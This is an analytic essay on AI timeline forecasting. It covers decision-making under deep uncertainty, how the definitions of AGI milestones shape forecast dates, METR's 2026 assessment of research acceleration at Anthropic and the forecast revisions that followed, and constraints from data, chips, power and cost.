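In their example, four experts disagree about future rainfall and demand for timber, and a local government has to choose one of three plans for managing a forest and the floods downstream. One plan is the best if the future resembles the past, but in a wet future it scores −2 while the best plan scores 3, a regret of 5. The other two plans never have a regret above 1, so officials can reject the first without deciding which expert is right.

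A hypothetical example shows how this might work for AI. Suppose a government is choosing between a crash programme of emergency safeguards, a slow programme of building institutions, and a mixture of the two. The value of each option depends on when some agreed form of AI arrives. Expert A gives a 60% chance of arrival by 2028, 30% for 2029–2034 and 10% for later. Expert B gives 10%, 30% and 60% for the same periods.

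| Programme | Value if by 2028 | Value if 2029–2034 | Value if later | Expected value, A | Expected value, B | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 10 | 4 | 1 | 7.3 | 2.8 | 4.7 |
| Slow | 0 | 5 | 10 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 4.8 |
| Mixed | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5.6 | 5.1 | 2.4 |

The crash programme's expected value under A is the sum of each value times its probability: 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 7.3. The last column compares each programme with the best one under each expert. If B is right, the crash programme is worth 2.8 and the slow one 7.5, so choosing the crash programme means a regret of 4.7. The mixed programme is not the best under any expert, but its worst regret is about half that of the others.

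A government that can agree on how far to trust each expert does not need the last column. Let w be the weight on A, from 0 to 1. The expected values are then:

- **Crash:** 2.8 + 4.5w
- **Slow:** 7.5 − 5w
- **Mixed:** 5.1 + 0.5w

The slow programme is best if w is below 43.6%, the crash programme if w is above 57.5%, and the mixed programme in between. If the agreed value of w is 80%, the crash programme is worth 6.4 and the mixed programme 5.5, so choosing the mixed programme as a precaution would lose 0.9.

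Here, whether people treat the date as a matter of risk or of deep uncertainty affects which programme they should choose. If they can agree on the weight, they should choose the programme with the highest expected value, which is usually one of the extremes. If they can't, the mixed programme protects them from a large mistake. The classification makes no difference if everyone's weight falls on the same side of both thresholds. For example, people who say 60% and people who say 90% disagree about the date but would all choose the crash programme.

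The thresholds are also close together. The mixed programme has the highest expected value only if the chance of arrival by 2028 is between about 32% and 39%. The published forecasts for 2030 differ by much more than that.

Minimising the worst regret can also mislead, by favouring a compromise that isn't reasonably good in its own right. Suppose the mixed programme were worth only 4 whenever AI arrived. Its worst regret would be 3.5, still the smallest of the three programmes. But tossing a coin between the crash and slow programmes would have an expected value of 4.9 under A and 5.15 under B, so both experts would prefer the coin toss.

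The example assumes that everyone accepts the values in the table, which makes it easier than the real problem in one respect. Narayanan and Kapoor think that drastic measures against superintelligent AI would make matters much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. Someone who agrees with them might give the crash programme a negative value for late arrival, and so disagree with the programme's supporters even if they all expected the same date.

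### Whether "plausible" hides a probability

People who favour probabilities can object that scenario planners use them without admitting it. Planners leave out futures they consider too unlikely, such as an asteroid destroying every data centre next year, so calling a future plausible means giving it at least some minimum probability. Savage's followers would add that a government that picks the mixed programme is acting as if w were between 43.6% and 57.5%, whatever it claims to believe.

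The first part of this is correct, and the choice of minimum can matter a great deal. Regret can be calculated without the experts' probabilities. If the government compares the programmes in each period separately, the worst regrets are 9 for crash, 10 for slow and 5 for mixed, so it again chooses the mixed one. But if it drops arrival by 2028 from the list as implausible, the slow programme is best or tied for best in every remaining period. If it drops arrival after 2034 instead, the crash programme has the smallest worst regret. The choice of which periods to list can therefore determine which programme the government chooses.

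It is still much easier to agree on a minimum than on a full distribution. Experts A and B could argue for years over whether the chance of arrival by 2028 is 10% or 60%, but both think it is high enough to plan for. Kalra and colleagues also consider likelihoods at the end, once the analysis has found the conditions in which an option fails. They then ask whether those conditions are likely enough to justify a different choice. For the invented programmes, officials would have to decide only whether the chance of early arrival is above 39%, below 32% or too uncertain to tell. Savage demands more than this, and people who can't agree on a number may be able to make that judgment.

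### Uncertainty as a reason to wait

The other common objection is that talk of deep uncertainty gives governments an excuse to do nothing. According to Kalra and colleagues, many people who were reluctant to act on climate change cited uncertainty as a reason to wait. Sarma and colleagues reject this reason for delay on AI, because experts will probably go on disagreeing until AGI either arrives or clearly fails to.

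Robust planning treats waiting as one more option to test. Suppose the government does nothing until 2029 and then starts building institutions, and this is worth 0 if AI arrives by 2028, 2 if it arrives in 2029–2034 and 9 if it arrives later. The expected value is 1.5 under A and 6 under B. The worst regret is 5.8, higher than for any other programme, and the slow programme is at least as good as waiting in every period. Waiting would look better if it brought useful information or if starting early were expensive, but a government would have to argue for those claims.

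Starting early has drawbacks. Sarma and colleagues list money that could have gone to present problems, rules that suit large companies better than small ones, and research that nobody attempts. The lost research is easy to ignore because it can't be counted. They also point out that anyone can defend almost any precaution by appealing to a large enough catastrophe.

They favour measures that would be useful on any timeline, such as training experts in government, testing AI systems and tracking their abilities. LawAI, a research institute, promotes a similar policy called "radical optionality", which aims to keep choices open while the path of AI is unclear. Kalra and colleagues give a reason to prefer reversible steps. A city that bans building on land that may flood can lift the ban if the land proves safe, but it can't easily remove a neighbourhood once it is built.

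However, the measures that Sarma and colleagues call robust are not robust to the earliest dates. New institutions take years to become useful, and they concede that much of their programme would come too late on the shortest timelines. The zero for slow institution-building in the invented table represents this problem. A government that takes 2028 seriously also needs some measures that work within months.

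Those who see AI as a normal technology face a similar criticism. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects what it takes to be Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to leave speculative risks aside and not to prepare for risks that are some way off. Narayanan and Kapoor do want governments to act, mainly by making society more resilient to whatever AI does. But even a policy that works on every timeline needs funding, and they acknowledge in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that governments have so far been reluctant to invest in resilience.

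Sarma and colleagues try to prevent drift by matching each kind of policy to its own evidence. Security measures should respond to what AI can demonstrably do, even before it is on sale. Support for research should continue regardless of forecasts. Help for workers can follow observed job losses, as long as governments have already set up the funds and retraining schemes.

They also suggest events that should make planners reconsider long timelines, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks by itself or automating more than half of AI research. The first may not be far away, given the latest time horizons. But they doubt that such events should trigger a fixed response, because people struggle to choose the right threshold in advance and then argue about what it means once AI has crossed it. AI has already passed professional exams and crossed several other thresholds that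 once seemed remarkable, but none of them alone led to a dramatic change in policy.

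## Whether the milestones are defined well enough to have a date

If people argue about what a threshold means after AI has crossed it, they probably didn't agree on what it meant when they forecast it. Published milestones vary widely in precision, so some of the difference between forecasts comes from how the milestones are defined rather than from beliefs about AI.

### What would verify each milestone

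The easiest definitions to check are lists of tests. The forecasting site Metaculus uses such a list for its question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), and the prediction market Manifold copied the rules for a question of the same title. They require a single unified software system to pass every test. In one test, human judges exchange text, images and audio with the system for two hours and try to tell it from a person. The event is clearly defined, but the Metaculus forecast of its date was still very uncertain in October 2025, with a median of June 2033, a quarter of the probability before October 2028 and a quarter after June 2045.

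Sarma and colleagues think that questions limited to testable criteria produce earlier dates than surveys do, because they leave out whatever can't be tested, and a milestone with fewer requirements is easier to reach.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with a well-educated adult on ten abilities, including reasoning, vision and working memory, based on a standard psychological theory of human intelligence. Each ability is scored out of 10, and a total of 100 counts as AGI. GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 scored 57.

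A straight line through those two scores reaches 100 in early 2029. But both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories, so there is no trend to extend for that ability. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that equal weights give a system credit for quick processing even if it retains nothing between sessions. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that a system could score 90 in total and still have a kind of amnesia, that other weights would be reasonable, and that graders may disagree. They recommend publishing the ten scores along with the total.

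A definition can also be easy to check but fail to capture general intelligence. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly counted AI that can generate $100 billion in profit as AGI. Accountants could check that profit, but as Hendrycks and colleagues point out, the iPhone earns billions without being generally intelligent.

| Milestone | What would verify it | What people could still dispute |
|---|---|---|
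| HLMI | Machines beating workers on quality and cost at every task | What counts as a task |
| Full automation of labour | The same for every occupation | Which duties belong to an occupation |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Comparisons with leading experts in many fields | How many failures "virtually all" tasks allows |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI | A score of 100 across ten abilities | The grading and the choice of abilities |
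| Metaculus's general AI | Passing the listed tests | Whether the tests capture what matters |
| Transformative AI | Statistics on growth, research or jobs | Which statistic, and how much of the change AI caused |

### The 69-year gap

The best evidence that wording matters comes from a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that Grace, Stewart and colleagues ran in autumn 2023 and reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They asked some researchers when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive, defined as when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human ...". They asked others about full automation of labour, when "all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that machines could do each one better and more cheaply than people. They told both groups to ignore work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service,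 and to judge what machines could do, whether or not anyone would use them.

The averaged forecasts gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation by 2116. This is odd. An occupation is either a large task or a bundle of smaller ones, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and full automation should come no later than HLMI. Two earlier surveys found the same pattern. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported the 2016 survey, put full automation 122 years away.

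| Survey | HLMI, 50% chance by | Full automation, 50% chance by | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Grace and colleagues do not know the reason. In *High Level Machine Intelligence and Full Automation of Labor*, a former employee of AI Impacts, which ran the surveys, reviews the possible explanations and finds none completely satisfactory.

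The researchers asked about HLMI were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The others were not, so they may have allowed for a war or a collapse. The former employee doubts that many people read the questions so closely, or that they thought a disaster of that size likely enough before 2047 to make much difference to their answers.

Another possibility is that respondents ignored the instruction about feasibility and estimated when employers would actually replace their staff. That would mean they expected employers to keep hiring people for more than fifty years to do work that machines do better and more cheaply. A reader of the post suggests that respondents found the idea itself off-putting. Automating every occupation includes automating the jobs of chief executives and politicians, and someone who thinks of AI as a tool may expect that only in the distant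 future.

The former employee's best guess is that people understood "task" in different ways. The word may suggest something mental, or something narrow and well specified, while an occupation also includes physical work and vague responsibilities. The earlier questions could have strengthened this impression. People asked about HLMI had first estimated dates for a few specific tasks, from a list that included folding laundry and writing a hit song. People asked about full automation had first estimated dates for four occupations, and on average they expected machines to be able to do the work of surgeons and AI researchers later than the other group expected them to do any of the listed tasks.

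This explanation is the most convincing, since it assumes only that people took ordinary words in their ordinary sense. But it probably isn't complete, because the form of a question can change the date even when the milestone stays the same. Researchers asked to name a year for each probability put HLMI 17 years away, while those asked for a probability for each year put it 34 years away.

The figure of 2116 is also less reliable than it seems. Half the respondents gave probabilities only for dates up to 50 years ahead, and their probabilities for later dates come from a fitted curve. The curve assumes that full automation will happen eventually, so it gives a distant year even when a respondent thinks it may never happen. The former employee is comfortable reading 2116 as "maybe never".

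Averaging the two groups' answers doesn't help if they had different events in mind. Tom Adamczewski combined the answers into a single forecast of 2073, which is hard to interpret unless HLMI and full automation are the same thing. Asking the same people both questions would be a better start. Researchers could also check in the existing answers whether people who had just estimated dates for harder tasks gave later dates for HLMI.

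Even the abbreviation HLMI is ambiguous. Müller and Bostrom used it in an older survey for machines that can carry out most professions as well as a typical person, a much weaker requirement than the 2023 survey's. Sarma and colleagues warn readers about definitions, but they attach the older wording to the 2023 survey when they describe the 69-year gap.

### From capability to social effect

Forecasts can also refer to different stages of the same development. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it is deployed in widely used products and when it measurably affects productivity, jobs or security. Computer scientists usually forecast the first stage and economists the last.

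"AGI by 2030" and "no large effect on jobs before 2045" can therefore both be true. Suppose a company has a model in 2030 that does most office work as well as people. Customers might need until 2036 to buy enough of it, settle who is liable for its mistakes and reorganise their staff around it. National employment figures might then not change much until 2045, a total delay of 15 years. Electricity took longer in American factories, raising productivity across the sector only two to four decades after the first firms adopted it.

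The delay could be much shorter for AI. Software spreads over the internet, ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and a capable AI might help companies install it. So the two forecasts are compatible, but the second still needs its own evidence. Epoch AI's *Challenges in Predicting AI Automation* finds that most methods estimate when AI will be technically able to do a task, and neglect costs, the reorganisation of work and society's decisions. Many also fail to separate partial from full automation.

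HLMI and Top-Expert-Dominating AI belong to the first stage. The Forecasting Research Institute counts a system as AGI only if it is on sale, so its AGI can't arrive before the second stage. Transformative AI belongs mostly to the third. If a company built Top-Expert-Dominating AI and kept it to itself, the institute's panel could correctly report that AGI, by its definition, did not yet exist.

How a milestone is defined matters to planners as well as to forecasters. Sarma and colleagues report that participants in exercises held in 2024 recommended very different policies depending on how they defined AGI and how much warning they expected.

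### Uneven ability

All these definitions would be easier to use if AI approached human level in everything at about the same time, but it has not. In the 2023 survey, the averaged forecast for solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was 27 years, slightly later than HLMI. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI has since contributed to formally verified progress on one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem on the equations of fluid flow, though leading models still fail at some very simple tasks.

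To measure such failures, Kelly and colleagues collected 544 questions that people find easy. One is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text.

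The researchers built the exam from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen in ordinary use. But small error rates matter in long tasks. If an AI gets each step right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete 25 steps without a mistake only 47% of the time.

AI's uneven abilities are a serious objection to giving AGI a single date, because the date depends on how the definition combines strengths and weaknesses. Suppose AI reaches human level in nine of ten abilities in 2027 and in the tenth in 2045. AGI arrives in 2027 if the definition requires 90% of the abilities, and in 2045 if it requires all of them. Two forecasters who both expect this could therefore publish dates 18 years apart and appear to disagree about how AI will progress.

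A definition can solve this by specifying how many failures it allows. HLMI allows none, so its date depends entirely on whatever AI learns last. The definition of Top-Expert-Dominating AI uses "virtually all", which allows some failures but doesn't specify how many.

### Whether AGI has already arrived

In February 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued in *Nature* that current language models already have general intelligence. According to Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego, where they did the work, they looked for evidence at three increasingly demanding levels, as people do when they judge one another. Models have passed the first level, ordinary conversation, including a Turing test in which judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time. They have also passed the expert level, which includes gold medals at academic olympiads. The remaining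 level requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few people have ever made.

Chen and colleagues think critics hold AI to a higher standard than people, since no human can do everything or avoid every error. They also regard speed and profitability as possible results of intelligence, not part of it.

In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, on the news site Daily Nous, philosophers criticized the article's definition of AGI. Daniel Story noticed that the article defines AGI as the ability to do nearly every mental task people can do, then dismisses requiring tasks that need a body as a human-centred bias. Will Conner thought general intelligence might require forming and pursuing new goals, and found the article's reply too brief. Tim Maudlin rejected behaviour as a sufficient test, because a large enough table of prepared answers could in principle behave intelligently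 without being intelligent.

More testing would not resolve Maudlin's objection, since he and Chen can agree on everything a model does. Chen's dispute with Hendrycks and colleagues is narrower. Both sides compare AI with an individual person and leave out physical skill, but Chen considers AGI present, while Hendrycks and colleagues had put GPT-5 at 57% of the way there four months earlier. They differ mainly over whether a general intelligence may lack a basic human ability such as lasting memory. For anyone persuaded by Chen, the chance of AGI by 2030 is 100%, whatever happens to compute or time horizons.

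Chen and colleagues concede that "any exact threshold is inevitably arbitrary", but they think people can recognise clear cases without one. Toby Ord takes a similar view in his essay for Forethought, where he compares AGI to a cloud partway up a mountain and superintelligence to the clear air above it. Hikers can't say exactly when they entered the cloud, because the mist thickens gradually as they climb. Seeing it from below was still useful, because they brought a rope for the part with poor visibility.

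This is a good answer to people who say that vague terms are useless. It works best when the event is far away compared with how long people might disagree about whether it has happened. In 2000, five years of possible disagreement about whether AGI had arrived made little difference to a forecast of around 2050. Today, some forecasters revise their dates by months. If people could reasonably disagree from 2026 to 2031, a forecaster who says 2027 and one who says 2030 may be expecting the same events. Ord accepts that the concept becomes much less useful as the event gets close. He would set the bar higher than Chen does, but he thinks it is already debatable whether AI has reached it.

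He therefore plans around transformative AI, but he describes that loosely too. His examples include AI that could take over from humanity and AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and these could arrive many years apart. Nobody could safely observe the first, and confirming that the unemployment was permanent would take years.

### Thresholds based on what a company would do

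The AI Futures Project avoids arguments about intelligence by defining its milestones through a company's choices, such as whether it would rather lose its engineers than stop using AI for coding. Nobody has to decide what counts as a task or how to weigh memory against mathematics. An AI that miscounts coffee mugs can still qualify as an Automated Coder if the company would choose it over the engineers.

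The Automated Coder milestone is defined much more precisely than AGI, but it is easy to misread as the point at which programmers become unnecessary. Suppose a company's engineers could produce 100 units of software a month without AI, the AI could produce 110 without the engineers, and both together could produce 400. The company would rather keep the AI than the engineers, so the milestone has been reached, but dismissing the engineers would still cut output by nearly three-quarters.

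The choice is also hypothetical, because no company has to give up either its engineers or its AI, and outsiders can't see which it would rather keep. The comparison for a Superhuman AI Researcher is even harder to make, because the alternative is a team of the world's best researchers working without AI, which nobody is likely to assemble. Lifland and colleagues themselves say the definition only roughly marks when this AI arrives.

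### Which milestones pass

Metaculus's question passes the event test because it has rules that someone can apply, although this required leaving out some of what people mean by AGI. The Automated Coder comes close, since people can agree on what it means, but they need evidence from inside AI companies to tell whether it has been achieved. A company could supply that evidence by giving similar projects to an AI working alone and to engineers working without AI, then publishing the results. Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI would pass if a standing panel set the tests in advance and did the grading.

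The surveys did not define high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) or full automation of labour well enough for either to have a date, since respondents apparently did not have the same event in mind. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a survey that used an alternative milestone, in which machines do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them in 2019. The survey took the tasks from O*NET, a database of occupations, so respondents could look up what counted.

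Researchers can also verify a threshold of 90% with a sample, unlike "every task". If machines beat the median worker on 285 of 300 tasks drawn at random, the true share is very probably between 92% and 98%, which is above the threshold. Even if they succeeded on all 300, they might still fail at up to 1% of all tasks, and no sample could rule out a few failures.

Top-Expert-Dominating AI also needs a more precise definition, one that replaces "virtually all" with a number and lists the fields. Transformative AI would be defined well enough to have a date if forecasters chose one statistic, such as a doubling of economic growth, and agreed on how to tell whether AI was the cause, but they would learn the date only years afterwards. Without a stated definition, "AGI" can't be given a date, however much evidence about AI there is.

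## Whether the trends will continue

People who agree on the definition of an Automated Coder can still disagree about what will lead to one, and they disagree mostly about trends. Every forecasting method extrapolates from some measured quantity, such as compute, task length, coding uplift or revenue, so it works only if that quantity keeps growing as before or the forecaster knows how its growth will change. In November 2026, forecasters learned that progress at one leading company had probably sped up over the past year by more than they had allowed for in their models.

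### METR's investigation of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff studying how fast Anthropic was improving its models. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and saw data that outsiders normally don't see, including the test scores of unreleased models, but they did not use those models. METR published the findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

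METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

The public part of the evidence is a composite score called AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), the score rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 points a year afterwards, 1.9 times as fast. The 95% interval for this ratio is 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. METR also tried other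 assumptions about how the difficulty of the test questions is distributed. Most fitted the data about equally well, but they gave ratios from 1.1, hardly a speed-up, to 2.9.

The scores might also show a single jump instead of a lasting change of pace. Judging by public models alone, one can argue that Anthropic made one large step when it built Claude Mythos, a more capable family of models, and otherwise carried on at its old pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the unreleased models rule this out. But they don't rule out a jump followed by faster progress. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos and a steeper line after it, which also matched the data quite well.

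| Analysis | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| METR, other assumptions about question difficulty | 1.1–2.9 |
| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| dprkay, with a jump at Mythos | 1.63 |
| dprkay, with a jump and a ten-week delay before the steeper line | 1.69 |

METR has two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to tests less than its competitors do. Anthropic may also have had an unusually slow period before October 2025, which would make a return to normal look like a speed-up.

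Outside readers cannot check the rest of the case. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Its reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. Bot Mutiny lists what METR saw but could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities before METR had reached a conclusion.

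Publishing the redacted evidence might not bring agreement either. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

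Forecast dates depend heavily on what caused the speed-up. If Anthropic sped up by hiring more people, it will need to keep hiring faster to maintain the pace. If AI caused it, each better model should help build the next one sooner, and the pace should keep rising.

METR guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration came from AI, but stressed that this was very uncertain. It thought other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to code, and that they now try far more. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

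Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out how much AI would have to help researchers for overall progress to double. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the investigation and did not see the unredacted report. The argument has three steps.

Effective compute grows by s + c factors of ten per year, where s comes from better algorithms and c from training compute. To double this growth while c stays the same, the contribution from algorithms has to rise from s to 2s + c, which multiplies it by 2 + c/s. If c is between half of s and all of s, the multiplier is between 2.5 and 3. Cotra widens this range to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speed-up is uncertain.

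Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, progress on algorithms rises with the square root of labour, so making progress two to three times faster takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the labour needed rises over time. Cotra's rough estimate is that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive.

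In informal polls at Anthropic, staff put the figure at about 12 on average. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence. In a review published in May, METR (2026) had already found that a similar Anthropic survey provided little information, partly because the sample was small and such questions are hard to answer accurately.

A tenfold increase is also hard to reconcile with the estimates from August, when Kokotajlo's central figure for coding uplift was only 2. AI's help could have grown very quickly in three months, the August estimate could have been much too low, or AI could account for less of the acceleration than METR thinks.

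Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues for the last of these. Cotra's calculation assumes that researchers get no extra compute for experiments. But when AI lets researchers test more ideas, their company has a strong reason to give them more compute. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI multiplies labour by K and the company also multiplies experiment compute by K, progress rises K-fold. Making progress on algorithms 2.5 times as fast then takes a 2.5-fold increase in labour, compared with about 5.3-fold if compute stays fixed. The 2.5-fold figure is much closer to the August estimate.

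With Tadepalli's weights, the part of METR's 80% attributed to AI falls to 44% of the acceleration (0.55 × 80%), and extra experiment compute accounts for the other 36%. METR's confidence about training compute does not settle this split, because experiment compute is budgeted separately. One researcher told METR that code no longer delayed the work, only ideas and compute did.

The weak point, which Tadepalli acknowledges, is the assumption that Anthropic can get more compute without paying a rising price for it. Anthropic has to buy extra computers or divert them from other uses, such as serving customers. If the price rises steeply, Anthropic will have added less compute, and AI will account for more of the 80%. For AI to account for all of it, the cost of extra compute would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling. 凤凰网 reports that the public version of METR's assessment leaves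 out the key research inputs, so outsiders can't tell who is right.

The disagreement affects the forecast because a company can shift its computers from other uses to research only once. A speed-up that depends on this shift will fade unless enough new chips arrive.

### The forecast revision of November 2026

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project revised its forecast dates. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI speeds up research by a factor of 1.7. This roughly matches METR's figures, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, which added to the baseline of 1 gives about 1.7. When they used their model to reproduce the AI 2027 scenario, it reached this pace only in about April 2027. If METR is right, AI reached it five months earlier than in a scenario that many people had considered too fast.

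In August their model had given this less than a 4% chance, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, and Kokotajlo had given a Superhuman AI Researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They based their new forecast, in which it probably arrives in 2027, on several calculations:

| Method | What it uses | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, filtered | Only the runs that match a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |
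| Research taste | The recent pace of progress, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift per index point | How much extra research speed each point on the capabilities index brings | July or December 2027 |
| Automation levels | Anthropic's chart of how much of its research AI carries out | Late 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | Better software leading to still better software | Some time in 2027 |
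| Labour uplift | Anthropic employees' reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |

Research taste is skill in deciding which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. A Superhuman AI Researcher needs this skill. Without it, a person would still have to choose what to try next, even if the AI wrote all the code.

For the filtered model, the forecasters ran the August model many times with different inputs and kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate. Fewer than 4% of Kokotajlo's runs would have passed this filter. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later, because most of the runs that had passed the first filter had a larger speed-up.

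One can read the table as evidence that the date is becoming clearer. Although the methods use different quantities, their dates all fall within about a year and a half. Several methods also ignore any further speed-up from AI, so in that respect their dates are more likely to be too late than too early. The research taste date does not depend much on METR's disputed ratio. At 29 points a year, the index would rise about 24 points in the ten months from early November 2026 to September 2027. At only 1.1 times the old pace, the same rise would take about 18 months, which would move the date to spring 2028.

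But that calculation assumes a figure for how far AI still has to go, which nobody has measured well. In a typical run of the filtered model, AI had matched a median researcher's taste by September 2026. METR's finding in November that AI models designed no useful tests gives some reason to doubt that. If AI has three times as far to go as the forecasters think, the ten months become thirty, and the date moves to 2029.

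As in August, the methods are less independent than they look. Most rely on one year of data from one company, Anthropic, and two use judgements by the company or its employees of how much AI is helping. If Anthropic had an unusual year, nearly all the dates are wrong in the same direction.

The model gave a speed-up of 1.7 by November only a 4% chance, so the speed-up can also be read as evidence against the model. Bayes' rule shows how much it should lower a forecaster's confidence. Suppose that in August the forecaster was 80% confident in the model, and thought the speed-up had a 30% chance if the model was wrong. The chance that the model was right and the speed-up happened was then 3.2% (0.8 × 4%), and the chance that the model was wrong and the speed-up happened was 6% (0.2 × 30%). After the speed-up, confidence in the model falls to 3.2 / 9.2, or about 35%. Keeping only the model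 runs that match METR's number does not fix this, because those runs may match it for the wrong reasons and so be a poor guide to what happens next.

The model's authors considered different inputs and changes to its structure to find out what had gone wrong, but could not reach strong conclusions. Their not knowing which part failed is a strong reason against treating the model's dates as a matter of risk, but it does not make later dates more likely. The model predicted slower progress than occurred, so anyone who rejects it for that error still has to explain why progress would now slow down.

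This was not the first break in trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, examined four measures of ability and found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three, because of reasoning models. Forecasters who drew a straight line in early 2024 would therefore have had to redraw it twice by the end of 2026. Two breaks are too few to estimate reliably how often breaks occur, but they make it hard to defend any forecast to 2030 that doesn't allow for another.

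### Data, chips, power and money

Both of those breaks were accelerations, but some forecasters expect a slowdown. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) said that training compute and the human research workforce would grow more slowly, and that this would slow progress unless AI made up the difference. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind METR's finding.

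If compute grows fivefold a year and developers split it evenly between model size and training data, the data has to grow about 2.2-fold a year (the square root of five), or 25-fold in four years. The supply of human-written text grows much more slowly. Developers have partly avoided this problem with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks that a computer can score and so generates much of its own training material. But dprkay suspects that reinforcement learning already takes up so much of the training budget that its share may not be able to double again. Reinforcement learning would then grow only as fast as the whole budget.

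**Chips.** If a developer's need for computing power grows fivefold a year and the world's supply of AI chips grows only 2.5-fold, the developer's share of that supply has to double every year. A company that starts with 10% would need 80% after three years. Long before then, it would be competing with every other developer and with its own customers for the same chips.

**Power.** Companies are already building the large data centres that will open in 2028. A shortage of electricity could delay the sites planned for 2029 or 2030, but it would affect a forecast for 2027 only if it also delayed projects under way.

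If the most expensive training run of 2026 costs $1 billion and costs keep rising 3.5-fold a year, the most expensive run would cost about $43 billion in 2029 and $150 billion in 2030. The cost would pass Cotra's old ceiling of 1% of the largest country's GDP, roughly $300 billion for the United States, early in 2031. Investors would have to agree to each increase before they had seen much return on the last.

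Using AI to do research is becoming expensive too. According to OpenAI figures that dprkay cites, its researchers at the 90th percentile of AI use were using $7,500 worth of tokens a day by mid-August, about twice as much as five weeks earlier. Even if the real cost to OpenAI is only a tenth of the listed price, four more doublings would bring it to $12,000 a day per researcher, or about $3 million in a working year. Cheaper models would help, but dprkay thinks more efficient use of tokens might delay the problem by only a few months.

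Apart from the cost of tokens, these limits would mainly take effect towards the end of the decade. If AI can take over research in 2027, most of the limits will come too late to prevent it. If it can't, they could make the wait much longer, because developers will have lost the rapid growth in compute that has driven much of their progress. This is a good reason to distrust any narrow range of dates, including one in the early 2030s.

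### What the forecasts leave out

People could also decide to slow AI development. The AI Futures Project's dates do not account for this. In August, Lifland and colleagues assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, and in November they assumed that nobody deliberately slows it substantially.

These two conditions differ slightly. A company that uses half its computers to serve paying customers rather than to do research is not going as fast as is technically feasible, but it has not deliberately slowed down either. Comparing the August and November dates therefore means comparing forecasts with slightly different assumptions as well as different milestones.

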